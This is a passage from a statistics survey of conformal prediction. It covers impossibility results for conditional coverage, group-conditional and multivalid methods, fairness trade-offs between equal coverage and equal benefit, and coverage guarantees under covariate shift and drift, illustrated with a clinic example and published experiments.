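Perhaps a guarantee for every single input is more than a clinic needs. Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, which accepts that some rare kinds of patient get poor predictions but rules this out for any sizeable group. The user chooses a minimum group size δ, and for every distribution and every set G of inputs with a probability of at least δ, the method must satisfy

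P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, coverage must be at least 95% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients, however the group is defined. Setting δ = 1 gives marginal coverage, and requiring the condition for every δ above zero gives conditional coverage.

There is an easy way to meet this requirement. Run the ordinary method with a miscoverage level of αδ instead of α. The misses inside a group cannot outnumber all the misses, so

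P(miss | X ∈ G) = P(miss and X ∈ G) / P(X ∈ G) ≤ αδ/δ = α.

For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this means 99.5% marginal coverage. Among 1,000 patients, the expected number of misses is at most 5. Even if all 5 fall in the same group of 100, coverage in that group is 95%.

Going from 95% to 99.5% coverage makes the intervals 43% wider if the errors are normal with the same spread everywhere. The increase is larger with heavier tails, and for a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom the width more than doubles. At 99.5% coverage, the threshold is finite only with at least 199 calibration cases. Guaranteeing 95% coverage within groups that make up 1% of cases requires 99.95% marginal coverage and at least 1,999 calibration cases.

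Barber and colleagues call this solution naive and then prove that essentially nothing beats it. Let L(p) be the smallest average length of any intervals with marginal coverage p, for someone who knows the distribution completely. If the inputs have no probability of their own, every method that meets the subgroup requirement has an average length of at least

(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ)

for the value of c between 0 and 1 that makes this expression smallest. The constant c allows for a small trick. A user can aim for a marginal coverage of 1 − cαδ, which is stricter than necessary, and then replace a random share of the intervals with the empty set. At c = 1 this is the easy solution, and at c = 0 it is the coin toss. For normal errors with the same spread everywhere and the values of α and δ above, the minimum is at c = 1. No method can then have shorter intervals on average than the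 best 99.5% intervals.

The reason is that the requirement affects more groups than it seems to. It is stated only for groups defined by the inputs. The 10% of patients whose response to the drug was most unusual for someone with their records can't be identified from the inputs, because membership in this group depends on the outcomes. Barber and colleagues prove that coverage must still be at least 95% in this group.

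We can see why by replacing the population with a list of a billion patients drawn from it. If the records include an exact measurement, no two patients on the list have the same records, so the records identify the patient and therefore the outcome. This means that the patients on the list with unusual outcomes can be defined as a group by their records alone, and the requirement applies to them. A sample of 1,000 from the list has less than a 0.1% chance of including anyone twice, so the method cannot distinguish it from a sample of the population, and its results must be almost the same for both. To contain 95% of the most unusual 10% of outcomes, the intervals must extend about as far into the tails as 99.5% intervals.

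*Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) describes the same theorem more positively. Useful prediction is impossible for single inputs but becomes possible once the groups have a minimum size, though it always follows trivially from ordinary marginal coverage.

### Conditions under which conditional coverage is possible

The proofs work only if inputs never repeat, no assumption links one input to its neighbours, and the sample size is fixed. The subgroup theorem also requires that any group can be chosen.

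If an input has a nonzero probability of occurring, a user can calibrate only on past cases with exactly that input. Vovk notes that this gives conditional coverage, with narrow sets if there are enough such cases. At a 90% target, narrow sets require at least nine cases per input. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 possible inputs, so even if all were equally common, a clinic would need more than 9,000 calibration cases to have nine of each.

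A model of the data also makes conditional coverage possible. The textbook interval for linear regression has coverage of exactly 1 − α at every x if the outcome is a linear function of x plus normal noise with the same spread everywhere. Tibshirani and colleagues contrast it with the distribution-free case. The assumption rules out P′, with its one wild point, and means that cases at other inputs provide information about x₀. The guarantee no longer holds if the relationship is curved or the noise is uneven.

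Smoothness is a milder assumption. If the distribution of outcomes changes only gradually with x, nearby cases can reasonably substitute for cases at x. Lei and Wasserman divide the inputs into small bins and build a conformal set in each one. Coverage within each bin holds for any distribution and sample size, because a bin has positive probability and can contain repeated observations. As the data grow and the bins shrink, coverage at every x approaches the target or a higher level, under regularity conditions on the distribution. If those conditions fail, coverage within each bin still holds. However, the guarantee at individual inputs holds only in the limit, so a clinic with 500 patients cannot use it to determine how far its coverage is from the target.

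Finally, the user can limit the groups. A patient probably cares about coverage among similar patients rather than in arbitrary groups, so Barber and colleagues also consider restricted families, such as all balls, where a ball contains every patient within some distance of a given point. Whether this helps depends on the family's VC dimension, a measure of complexity defined as the size of the largest set of points from which the family can pick out every subset. With a single input variable, the balls are intervals. They can pick out every subset of two points, but with three points no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. For balls in d dimensions, it is d + 1.

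In Barber and colleagues' method, a patient's threshold is the largest one calculated for any sufficiently big group the patient belongs to. The method gives valid coverage in every group of the family, and its intervals are close to the best possible of their kind if the VC dimension is small compared with δn/(log n)², where n is the number of calibration cases. Barber and colleagues also prove the same lower bound as before for balls with at least 2n + 1 input variables, if the guarantee has to hold for all exchangeable data and n counts the training cases too. With 1,000 past patients, this lower bound applies from 2,001 variables, so it affects a clinic with 20,000 gene readings per patient but not one with ten measurements. The VC dimension result contains unspecified constants, so it can't be used to calculate how many patients are enough. They also warn that finding the largest threshold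 may be impractical for nearly any family. Methods for a short list of groups named in advance are more practical.

### Between the average and the worst case

Another approach is to keep all inputs in view but to relax what coverage has to satisfy across them. Let m(x) be the miscoverage rate at input x. Marginal coverage limits the average of m(x), and conditional coverage limits its maximum. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control*, propose targets in between, of the form

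(average of m(X)ᵏ)^(1/k) ≤ α.

For k = 1 this is marginal coverage. As k increases, high miscoverage rates count for more, and in the limit only the highest one matters. In the clinic, m is 50% for a fifth of the patients and zero for the rest. With k = 1 the left side is 10%, which meets the target, but with k = 2 it is √(0.2 × 0.5²), or about 22%. To meet the target for k = 2, the clinic would have to raise coverage in the smaller group from 50% to about 78%, even with full coverage in the larger one.

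Even k = 2 is generally hard to achieve for single inputs. When each input occurs once, with one outcome, the data contain very little information about the square of m(x). Lee and Ren therefore replace m(x) with a local miscoverage rate, an average that gives more weight to cases closer to a randomly drawn centre. For k = 2, they draw one centre for every two calibration cases. The probability that two independent cases near the same centre both fall outside their sets is the square of the local miscoverage rate, so pairs of cases can be used to estimate that square. The method raises the threshold until the weighted share of pairs in which both cases fall outside their sets, with a small correction, is at most α². The guarantee is distribution-free and holds at any sample size.

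The method limits how often local coverage can be poor. With α = 10% and k = 2, the chance that the local miscoverage rate is 20% or more is at most (0.1/0.2)² = 25%, compared with 50% from marginal coverage alone. With k = 3, the limit is 12.5%. But the data requirements grow quickly with k, because the method compares a fraction of order k/n with αᵏ. At α = 10%, a finite threshold requires roughly 200 calibration cases for k = 2 and half a million for k = 5. Lee and Ren recommend k = 2.

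The method was tested in a simulation with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 10, noise five times as large above 8 as below it, and a target coverage of 80%. When the score was the absolute residual, split conformal prediction missed far too many outcomes for some inputs, probably those above 8. The new method missed outcomes less often at most inputs, but its prediction sets were wider. With a score based on estimated quantiles, which adapts to the noise, the two methods gave similar sets, and neither missed too many outcomes above 8.

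The method still uses one threshold for all inputs, so it can reduce the misses in a difficult region only by widening the intervals everywhere. In an idealised version of the simulation, the model predicts the mean perfectly and the target applies to m(x) itself. The split conformal interval then extends 1.8 times the smaller noise level to either side of the prediction, and covers 93% of outcomes below 8 and 28% above. The target for k = 2 more than doubles the width, to 3.8 times that noise level on either side, which raises coverage to practically 100% below 8 but only 55% above. Using a better score helps the difficult cases much more than applying a stricter guarantee to a poor score.

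Lee and Ren also predicted the number of growth rings in abalone shells from sex and six physical measurements. With 2,000 calibration cases, their method kept the estimated local miscoverage rate at or below the target at almost all test points, but split conformal prediction did not. If local miscoverage is below the target nearly everywhere, overall coverage must be higher than the target coverage, so here too the improvement comes with larger prediction sets than marginal coverage requires.

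### Inputs that determine the answer

Cherian doubts that conditional coverage is always the right goal. A side note in *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?* gives an example in which x is all the pixels of an image and y is its label, so it is unclear what is still random about y once x is fixed.

If a photo clearly shows a fox squirrel, its label is not random. For a given classifier and threshold, the prediction set for that photo either contains "fox squirrel" or does not, so coverage for this image is either 100% or zero. Averaging over calibration sets changes little, because the threshold hardly moves when the calibration set is large. A classifier with 90% marginal coverage therefore has almost no coverage on about a tenth of all images and almost full coverage on the rest. For any ordinary score, requiring 90% coverage on every image means requiring sets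 that are almost never wrong. The 10% is the classifier's failure rate over many images and does not describe any single image.

Blood pressure is different, because two patients with identical records can respond differently to the same drug. But the remaining randomness depends on what the clinic records. If it adds genetic data and scans to x, the outcome may become more predictable, which would move each patient's conditional coverage closer to 0 or 1. Conditional coverage therefore depends on the data chosen to describe a patient as well as on the patient.

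For images, one alternative is to condition on less than the full input. The method in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage* (2025) conditions on the classifier's confidence and a "trust score", a separate measure of how much to rely on its prediction. Many images have similar values of both, and the classifier is right about some of them and wrong about others, so 90% coverage among them is a meaningful target. The method reduced coverage gaps on four large image collections. On clinical photos of skin conditions, it also improved coverage across skin types without being given the skin type in each photo.

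## What can be guaranteed for groups, classes and similar cases?

A clinic that cannot guarantee 90% coverage for each patient may still want 90% coverage among women, patients over 65 or patients with a certain diagnosis. This weaker goal is called group-conditional coverage, and it requires coverage within each group that the user names in advance.

### Separate calibration

If the groups don't overlap, the user can split the calibration cases by group and run the ordinary method separately in each. A new patient then gets the threshold for her own group. This is called Mondrian conformal prediction. The rank argument applies within each group as it does for the whole population, so coverage in a group with m calibration cases is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(m + 1).

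In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) tried this on a US survey of 15,656 people. They predicted how much each person used medical services, on a logarithmic scale, with a target coverage of 90%. The table gives averages over 40 random splits of the data.

| Score | Thresholds | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Length, non-white | Length, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
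| Absolute residual | one for all | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Absolute residual | one per group | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
| Quantile-based | one for all | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.53 | 3.08 |
| Quantile-based | one per group | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.53 | 3.10 |

With the absolute residual, separate thresholds closed a gap of five percentage points by lengthening the intervals for white people and shortening them for everyone else.

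The groups can also be the classes being predicted. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, imagine a system for reading head scans that has 90% coverage overall but never includes brain haemorrhage in its prediction sets. A doctor would want 90% coverage among the patients who have a haemorrhage. The true class of a new case is unknown, so a class-conditional method compares each candidate label's score with the threshold for that label.

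The imbalance can be large in practice. On ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, Ding and colleagues measured 89.8% overall coverage with a single threshold. The prediction sets contained the correct label for only 50.8% of water jug photos, but for 99.2% of flamingo photos.

Setting a separate threshold for each class takes a lot of data. With an average of 10 cases per class, about a third of the classes will by chance have fewer than the nine needed for a finite threshold, so every prediction set includes their labels. The average set had 354 labels, compared with 1.9 when all classes shared a single threshold. With 75 cases per class, the average fell to 4.2.

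Coverage also varies widely in small classes. A class with exactly 10 cases has a 10.7% chance of coverage below 80%. When classes averaged 10 cases each, class coverage was typically 7.7 percentage points away from 90% with separate thresholds and 5.2 points away with a single threshold.

Ding and colleagues pool classes whose scores have similar distributions and calibrate one threshold per cluster. With 20 cases per class, this reduced the average deviation from the target coverage to 3.9 points, with sets of 2.7 labels, compared with 5.4 points and 23 labels for separate thresholds. The theorem guarantees coverage only for each cluster as a whole. Coverage for a single class can fall short by up to ε, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of any two classes in the cluster. Because ε is unknown in practice, the improvement for individual classes is an empirical finding.

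Calibrating each group separately gives no rule for choosing the threshold for a woman over 65 if "women" and "over 65" are both on the list. The clinic could calibrate every combination separately, but it would soon run out of cases. Barber and colleagues' rule gives each patient the largest threshold of any group she belongs to. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that this is valid but makes the sets too large.

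### Coverage as a weighted average

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle overlapping groups by rewriting conditional coverage. Let 1{Y ∈ C(X)} be 1 if the prediction set contains the true answer and 0 if it does not. Coverage is exactly 1 − α at almost every x if and only if

E[ f(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every function f of x.

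At a 90% target, the second factor is 0.1 for a hit and −0.9 for a miss, so it averages zero when there are nine hits for each miss. The function f is the weight given to each case. The condition is marginal coverage if f is 1 for everyone, and coverage among women if f is 1 for women and 0 for men. The impossibility theorems apply again if the condition must hold for every f, so Gibbs and colleagues require it only for a family of functions that the user chooses. For groups, the family consists of all weighted sums of group indicators, where a group's indicator is the function equal to 1 inside the group and 0 outside.

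The threshold becomes a function g from the same family. For a clinic that names everyone, women and patients over 65, it is

g(x) = b₀ + b₁ × [woman] + b₂ × [over 65],

where each bracket is 1 if the description fits and 0 otherwise. Quantile regression finds the coefficients by minimising the total "pinball loss" over the scores. For a score S and threshold g, this loss is

(1 − α)(S − g) if S ≥ g, and α(g − S) if S < g.

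With α = 0.1, each unit by which a score exceeds its threshold adds 0.9 to the loss, and each unit by which it falls short adds 0.1. Raising b₁ slightly raises the threshold for women only. Each woman with a score above her threshold then reduces the loss at a rate of 0.9, and each woman with a score below hers increases it at a rate of 0.1. These effects cancel at the minimum, so there must be nine women below for each one above. The same argument applies to b₀ and b₂. The groups can overlap because minimizing over each coefficient produces this balance in its own group.

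So far the balance holds only for the scores in the regression, to which the fit has adapted. Gibbs and colleagues therefore borrow the device of full conformal prediction and include the new case:

1. Take a candidate answer y and compute its score s(x, y).
2. Add this score to the n calibration scores and fit the regression to all n + 1.
3. Keep y if its score is no larger than g(x) in that fit.

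When y is the true answer, the regression treats all n + 1 cases alike. The new case is then as likely as any other to be a miss, so the balance holds for it on average. A search can find the cutoff with a few fits, rather than one for every y, because if one score is too high to be kept, all higher scores are too. If the family contains only constants, the result is ordinary split conformal prediction.

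For independent draws from one distribution and d groups, the theorem gives, for every group G on the list,

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≤ 1 − α + d / ((n + 1) × P(X ∈ G)).

The lower bound on coverage holds for every distribution, but the upper bound holds only if the scores are continuous. Coverage can exceed the target because scores that lie exactly on the fitted threshold count as covered. With three groups and 1,000 calibration cases, this excess is at most 0.6 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population and at most 6 points for one that makes up 5%. A randomised version of the method removes the excess. The coverage probabilities are still averages over calibration sets.

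### An example with two overlapping groups

Suppose the clinic's patients are split equally among younger men, younger women, older men and older women, with age 65 separating younger from older. The model predicts how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Its absolute errors are spread evenly from 0 to 10 mmHg for younger men, from 0 to 20 for younger women and older men, and from 0 to 40 for older women. The clinic has so much calibration data that sampling error is negligible. The table shows the threshold for each kind of patient, with coverage in brackets.

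| Patients | One threshold | Largest threshold of any group | Quantile regression | One threshold per combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 24 (100%) | 24 (100%) | 8 (80%) | 9 (90%) |
| Younger women | 24 (100%) | 32 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 18 (90%) |
| Older men | 24 (100%) | 32 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 18 (90%) |
| Older women | 24 (60%) | 32 (80%) | 32 (80%) | 36 (90%) |
| All women | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
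| All over 65 | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Everyone | 90% | 95% | 90% | 90% |

The regression gives b₀ = 8 and b₁ = b₂ = 12. Coverage among women is the average of 100% and 80%, which equals the 90% target, and the same holds for patients over 65. The average threshold is 20, compared with 24 for the ordinary method and 30 for the rule that takes the largest threshold. Men and patients under 65 also get 90% coverage, although the clinic never named them, because the family also includes "everyone minus women" and "everyone minus patients over 65".

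But older women have only 80% coverage, because the list names the two groups they belong to but not the combination. Adding the effects of sex and age would predict errors of up to 30 mmHg for them, but their errors go up to 40 mmHg. If the clinic adds "women over 65" to the list, the regression has four coefficients for four kinds of patient and gives the thresholds in the last column. With ten attributes, the clinic can guarantee coverage for each one with 11 coefficients and add only the combinations it cares about. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends these guarantees to overlapping groups that depend on the answer as well as the inputs.

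### Multivalid prediction

Jung and colleagues had already run quantile regression on group indicators, but without including the new case. Prediction then takes less computation, because the same fit can be used for all new cases. Their guarantee holds with high probability for the user's calibration set, assuming the scores do not cluster too tightly around any value. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, this simpler method's coverage was noticeably too low when there was one coefficient for every 10 or 20 calibration cases, while the version that includes the new case stayed close to the target.

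Duchi, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, later proved a sharper result for the simpler method without the assumption about the scores. With high probability, the miscoverage rate in every named group exceeds α by at most about

constant × √( α × d × log n / (n × P(X ∈ G)) ),

plus a term that is smaller when n is large. The possible shortfall grows with the number of groups and is larger for rare ones. A lower bound by Areces and colleagues implies that, apart from the logarithm, no method that sets thresholds from the same data can improve on this rate in general.

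Jung and colleagues also wanted to rule out mixing full and empty prediction sets, which reaches 90% coverage in every group without using the data. They therefore define multivalid coverage, which requires 90% coverage among the members of each group who receive the same threshold. Their algorithm finds a group and a threshold where coverage is off, say 84% among women with a threshold of 20, shifts the threshold for those cases, and repeats. Each shift lowers the pinball loss by a minimum amount, so the process ends quickly. The proof again needs the assumption about the scores. On census data from the ten largest US states, with groups by race and gender, both of their algorithms came closer to the target in each group than a single threshold or the rule that takes the largest threshold.

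### Nearby cases and adaptive scores

Localized methods need no list of groups. They give more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new one, for instance in age, and use a weighted quantile of the scores as the threshold. *Conformal prediction with localization* (Guan, 2019) developed this approach. *Conformal prediction with local weights* (Hore and Barber, 2023) cites Guan's proof that even marginal coverage can be arbitrarily low in the simplest version. Guan's own method adjusts the quantile level to restore marginal coverage. It will probably improve local coverage too, but Angelopoulos and colleagues note that proving this requires strong technical conditions.

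Hore and Barber get a local guarantee by adding randomness. For a patient aged 52, their method draws a random age nearby, say 50, and weights the calibration patients by how close they are to 50. Among all new patients for whom the draw gives 50, ages near 50 are overrepresented by a known factor, and the weights apply the same factor to the calibration patients. The method has marginal coverage and approximate coverage in every region of inputs that meets certain regularity conditions. However, the same patient can get a different interval on a second run. In all localized methods, the user also has to decide how large the neighbourhood should be. If it is too small, it contains too few cases and the threshold can become infinite.

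*Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) compared several methods on simulated data with four overlapping groups. Gibbs and colleagues' method and the paper's own had accurate coverage in each group, and Hore and Barber's localized method and split conformal prediction did worse. The comparison favoured the first two methods, because their function families contained every combination of the four groups, while Hore and Barber's method had only a measure of distance.

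A better score can also make coverage more even across groups. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) proves only marginal coverage for the score based on estimated quantiles, not coverage within groups. Yet in the medical survey, this score left a coverage gap of only 1.1 points between white and non-white people, with one threshold for everyone. The result depends on how well the model estimates the quantiles, so it may not carry over to other data. Users can combine this score with Gibbs and colleagues' calibration, which works with any score.

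### Groups that nobody named

All the guarantees for groups require a list of the groups and data on who belongs to each. If a drug works erratically in patients with an undiagnosed kidney disease, coverage for those patients could be 50% while every group on the clinic's list has 90%. The method of Romano and colleagues needs a protected attribute such as race, and they note that the law sometimes forbids decision makers to know or use it.

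Naming every group that might matter does not work either. Gibbs and colleagues simulated data with many irrelevant inputs and found that using a larger family of functions made the prediction sets longer and increased the worst deviation from the target coverage. If the regression has more coefficients than there are calibration cases, it can fit every score exactly, and the prediction set then contains every possible answer.

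Their method does help a user look for groups with poor coverage. They predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities and asked for valid coverage when communities are weighted by their Black, white, Hispanic or Asian share of the population. The new method met this target, which split conformal prediction missed. It also improved coverage in the communities with the highest share of each group, where there was no guarantee. The fitted regression also estimated coverage around each community. The estimates were too low in places with older populations, and test data confirmed their accuracy for two selected communities. Such a search can only find groups that differ in the recorded inputs.

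Groups can also be learned from data. In another test, Gibbs and colleagues used microscope images to predict which of 1,339 genetic treatments a sample of cells had received. Coverage with a single threshold varied widely between laboratory experiments and cell types. A new image isn't labelled by experiment, so they trained a classifier to guess the experiment and used its probabilities as the functions in the family. Coverage was then good for all experiments and cell types. But the theorem applies only to weightings by the guessed probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee the even coverage they observed across the real experiments and cell types.

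### Equal coverage or equal benefit

Romano and colleagues proposed their method as a contribution to fairness. In their view, intervals reported as having 90% coverage should have it for every protected group. If the model predicts less well for one group, that group's intervals will be wider, and the decision maker will see the difference. They concede that one might call the unequal widths unfair, but they would rather show the difference than hide it.

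Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested prediction sets with 600 participants on three tasks: naming a person's occupation from a photo shown for one second, naming it from a short biography, and recognising an emotion in a voice. Each participant answered 50 questions, either without help or with one kind of prediction set. For each group of people in the data, the researchers estimated how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer. The last column shows the largest of these estimates divided by the smallest, so 1 means that all groups benefited equally.

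| Task and groups | Thresholds | Coverage gap | Gap in average set size | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, by age | one for all | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| Photos, by age | one per group | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | one for all | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
| Biographies, by gender | one per group | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
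| Voices, by gender | one for all | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
| Voices, by gender | one per group | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |

Equalising coverage made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. For photos of older people, the estimated odds of a correct answer were 9% lower than for participants without help, though this difference was not statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the less equal benefits to set size. Raising coverage for a group that is harder to classify requires adding labels to its sets, and larger sets help people less. They recommend equalising set sizes instead.

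Their data don't fit this explanation in every case. A third kind of set, which fixes the average number of labels, had almost the same size for women's and men's biographies (a gap of 0.01 labels), yet its ratio of benefits was 1.34, as high as with equal coverage. Many of the estimates for single groups are also imprecise.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, repeated the comparison with language models in place of the participants and added a task on predicting income. Separate thresholds again led to less equal benefits, but the size of the effect differed. In the voice task, the group that benefited most gained 79% more than the other group with models, compared with 28% more with people. Across five calibration methods, smaller coverage gaps went with less equal benefits on all four data sets, while smaller gaps in set size went with more equal benefits. Each trend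 rests on only five points, and Liu and colleagues describe it as a correlation. They favour calibrating by clusters of labels, with the same thresholds for all protected groups.

Equal set sizes also have a drawback, because the harder group's sets then miss the true answer more often than the stated 10%. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) uses another definition of fairness, equal coverage among people with the same outcome, and finds that this is generally incompatible with equal coverage overall. With the same model and score, a user can raise coverage for the harder group only by enlarging its sets. Romano and colleagues would treat wide intervals for one group as a reason to collect more data on it or to measure more informative inputs, which could reduce the gaps in both coverage and set size.

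## What happens to coverage when new data differ from the calibration data?

Every guarantee so far, whether for the average case or for a named group, assumes that the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. This assumption often fails in practice. For example, a clinic may calibrate on last year's patients and predict for this year's, who may be older or take a new version of the drug. These changes happen regardless of what the predictor does, unlike the feedback shifts in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), where the new inputs depend on the data already collected.

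### How much coverage a change can cost

Suppose the errors of the clinic's blood pressure model are spread evenly from 0 to 10 mmHg for patients under 65 and from 0 to 20 mmHg for older ones. The clinic calibrates on a very large sample in which 80% of patients are under 65. At a 90% target the threshold is 10 mmHg, which covers all the younger patients and half of the older ones. The clinic then opens a branch in a retirement town, where only 20% of patients are under 65. Coverage within each age group stays the same, but overall coverage falls to 60%, made up of the 20% of patients who are under 65 and half of the 80% who are older.

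The total variation distance between old and new data limits such losses. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. For a given calibration set with threshold q, "the score is at most q" is an event, so a new case has at most that much less chance of a score below q than an old case. For old cases this chance is at least 1 − α on average over calibration sets. Therefore

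P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − TV(old scores, new scores).

In the example, the two error distributions differ most in the probability of an error of at most 10 mmHg, which is 90% in the old data and 60% in the new. The distance is 0.3, and coverage falls by 30 points, the most the bound allows, so a tighter bound would require knowing more about the change. A change can also be harmless. If the new branch served only students, the distance would be 0.1 and coverage would rise to 100%.

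The distance between the patients is 0.6, because the event "under 65" has probability 80% in one population and 20% in the other. This distance can be 1 even when the errors have not changed, for instance if the records include the visit date. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) therefore stress in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that the distance between scores is what matters. They also note that an additive loss is most serious when α is small. With α = 1% and a distance of 0.05, the error rate can rise to 6%, six times the rate the user requested.

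A user cannot measure the distance with the calibration data alone. To keep coverage near its target, they have to know something about the change or observe its effects.

### Reweighting when only the inputs change

The retirement town has a different age mix, but the drug acts as before on patients of a given age. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the answer for a given input does not. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores coverage by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that have become more common.

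Let w(x) be the probability of input x in the new data divided by its probability in the old data. For patients under 65 this ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and for older ones it is 0.8/0.2 = 4. For a new case x, calibration case i gets the weight

w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

The new case has the remaining weight, which the method places at infinity because the new score is unknown. The threshold is the smallest value such that the calibration scores at or below it have a total weight of at least 1 − α. If all ratios are equal, every case has a weight of 1/(n + 1), and the method reduces to the ordinary one. In the example, the threshold rises from 10 to 17.5 mmHg. It covers all the younger patients and 87.5% of the older ones, for a total coverage of 20% + 70% = 90%.

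The proof modifies the rank argument. Suppose someone lists the n + 1 cases without saying which one is new. Under exchangeability, each case is equally likely to be the new one, but under covariate shift, its chance is proportional to its ratio w. The new score is therefore a draw from the weighted list, and it falls at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the same argument works for any change if the user knows the ratio for inputs and answers together. This is practical for label shift, such as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, because the ratio then depends only on the label. In general, however, the ratio depends on how the answers relate to the inputs in the new data, which is what the user is trying to predict.

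Reweighting makes the calibration set effectively smaller. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the ratios, divided by the sum of their squares. By this rule, 1,000 calibration patients, 200 of them older, have an effective sample size of about 308 when reweighted for the retirement town. With 30 calibration patients, 6 of them older, a new older patient's own weight is 4/34, or 11.8%. This exceeds α, so the interval is infinite, although the ordinary method needs only nine calibration patients for a finite interval. If the calibration set comes from a population with no patients over 90, reweighting cannot make it represent them.

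Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, each with five inputs. In each of 5,000 trials, they resampled the test cases to shift the distribution of two inputs. The ordinary method's coverage fell from 90.2% to 82.2%, and weighting with the true ratio restored it to 90.8%. The weighted method's coverage varied more from trial to trial than coverage without a shift, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

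Users rarely know the true ratio, but they can estimate it without any new labels. They train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, and if it gives an input a probability p of being new, p/(1 − p) is proportional to the estimated ratio. With two kinds of classifier, average coverage in the same test was 91.0%. The test was favourable because it had few input variables and an artificial shift of exactly the form that one of the classifiers assumes. The other classifier sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of being new, which implies an infinite ratio, so the researchers capped its probabilities. The theorem does not apply to estimated ratios.

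A clinic that calibrates each age group separately doesn't need a ratio to handle this kind of change. Its thresholds would be 9 and 18 mmHg, and 90% coverage in both groups means 90% coverage in any mix of the two. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that coverage at every input would also hold under any covariate shift, but no useful distribution-free method can guarantee coverage at every input.

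### Weights fixed in advance

Barber and colleagues assume neither a known ratio nor an unchanged relation between inputs and answers. The user assigns each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, with higher weights for cases that probably resemble the new one, such as recent cases. The new case has a weight of 1, again placed at infinity. Then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ × TV(R, Rⁱ), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

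Here R is the list of all n + 1 scores in order, and Rⁱ is the list after calibration case i and the new case swap places. The distance between R and Rⁱ is small if the swap is hard to detect from the scores. For independent cases, it is at most twice the distance between case i and the new case, because a swap changes two positions in the list.

The factor of two makes this bound weaker than the simple one when all calibration cases come from one distribution, but it also holds when each case has its own distribution. Suppose the chance of a "yes" alternates between 49% and 51% from one case to the next. A statistician could distinguish a long enough sequence of these cases from any exchangeable one, so comparing whole sequences gives no useful bound. But the chance of a "yes" differs by at most 2 percentage points between any two cases, so this bound limits the loss of coverage to 4 points,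 even with equal weights.

For gradual change, Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink by a constant factor with age, such as 0.99 for the latest case and 0.99² for the one before. If the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 in total variation distance with each case, the bound allows coverage to fall by 10 percentage points with 1,000 equally weighted calibration cases, but by only 2 with the shrinking weights. Abrupt changes are harder to handle because cases from before the change keep some weight for a while. With the same shrinking weights, the bound allows a loss of 37 percentage points when 100 cases have arrived since the change, and 5 after 300.

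Low weights also reduce the effective amount of data. With a factor of 0.99, the weights of all past cases add up to less than 99, so the new case always has a share of more than 1%. A user who asks for an error rate of 1% then gets infinite intervals, no matter how long the clinic has collected data. If the data are exchangeable after all, fixed weights preserve the coverage guarantee.

Barber and colleagues compared three versions of full conformal prediction at a 90% coverage target. The table shows average coverage, with average interval width in brackets.

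| Data | Equal weights | Fixed weights | Fixed weights, also used to fit the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with two abrupt changes | 83.5% (5.99) | 88.4% (6.83) | 90.6% (4.13) |
| Simulation with gradual drift | 83.8% (3.73) | 88.8% (4.29) | 90.7% (3.45) |
| Electricity transfers in Australia | 85.2% (0.565) | 89.0% (0.606) | 89.3% (0.527) |
| US election results by county | 74.3% | 82.0% | 84.0% |

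Randomly shuffling the electricity data raised the ordinary method's coverage to 89.9%, so the shortfall in the original data came from changes over time. Using the weights to fit the model as well narrowed the intervals, because the model then followed those changes.

The election test, the hardest, used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in Democratic votes in 1,957 counties elsewhere, giving more weight to counties with similar populations. This weighting improved coverage by up to ten percentage points but left it six points short of the target. The theorem allows such a shortfall because it subtracts an unknown distance from the coverage it guarantees. Barber and colleagues say that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new cases bear no resemblance to the old ones.

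### Correcting the error rate as answers arrive

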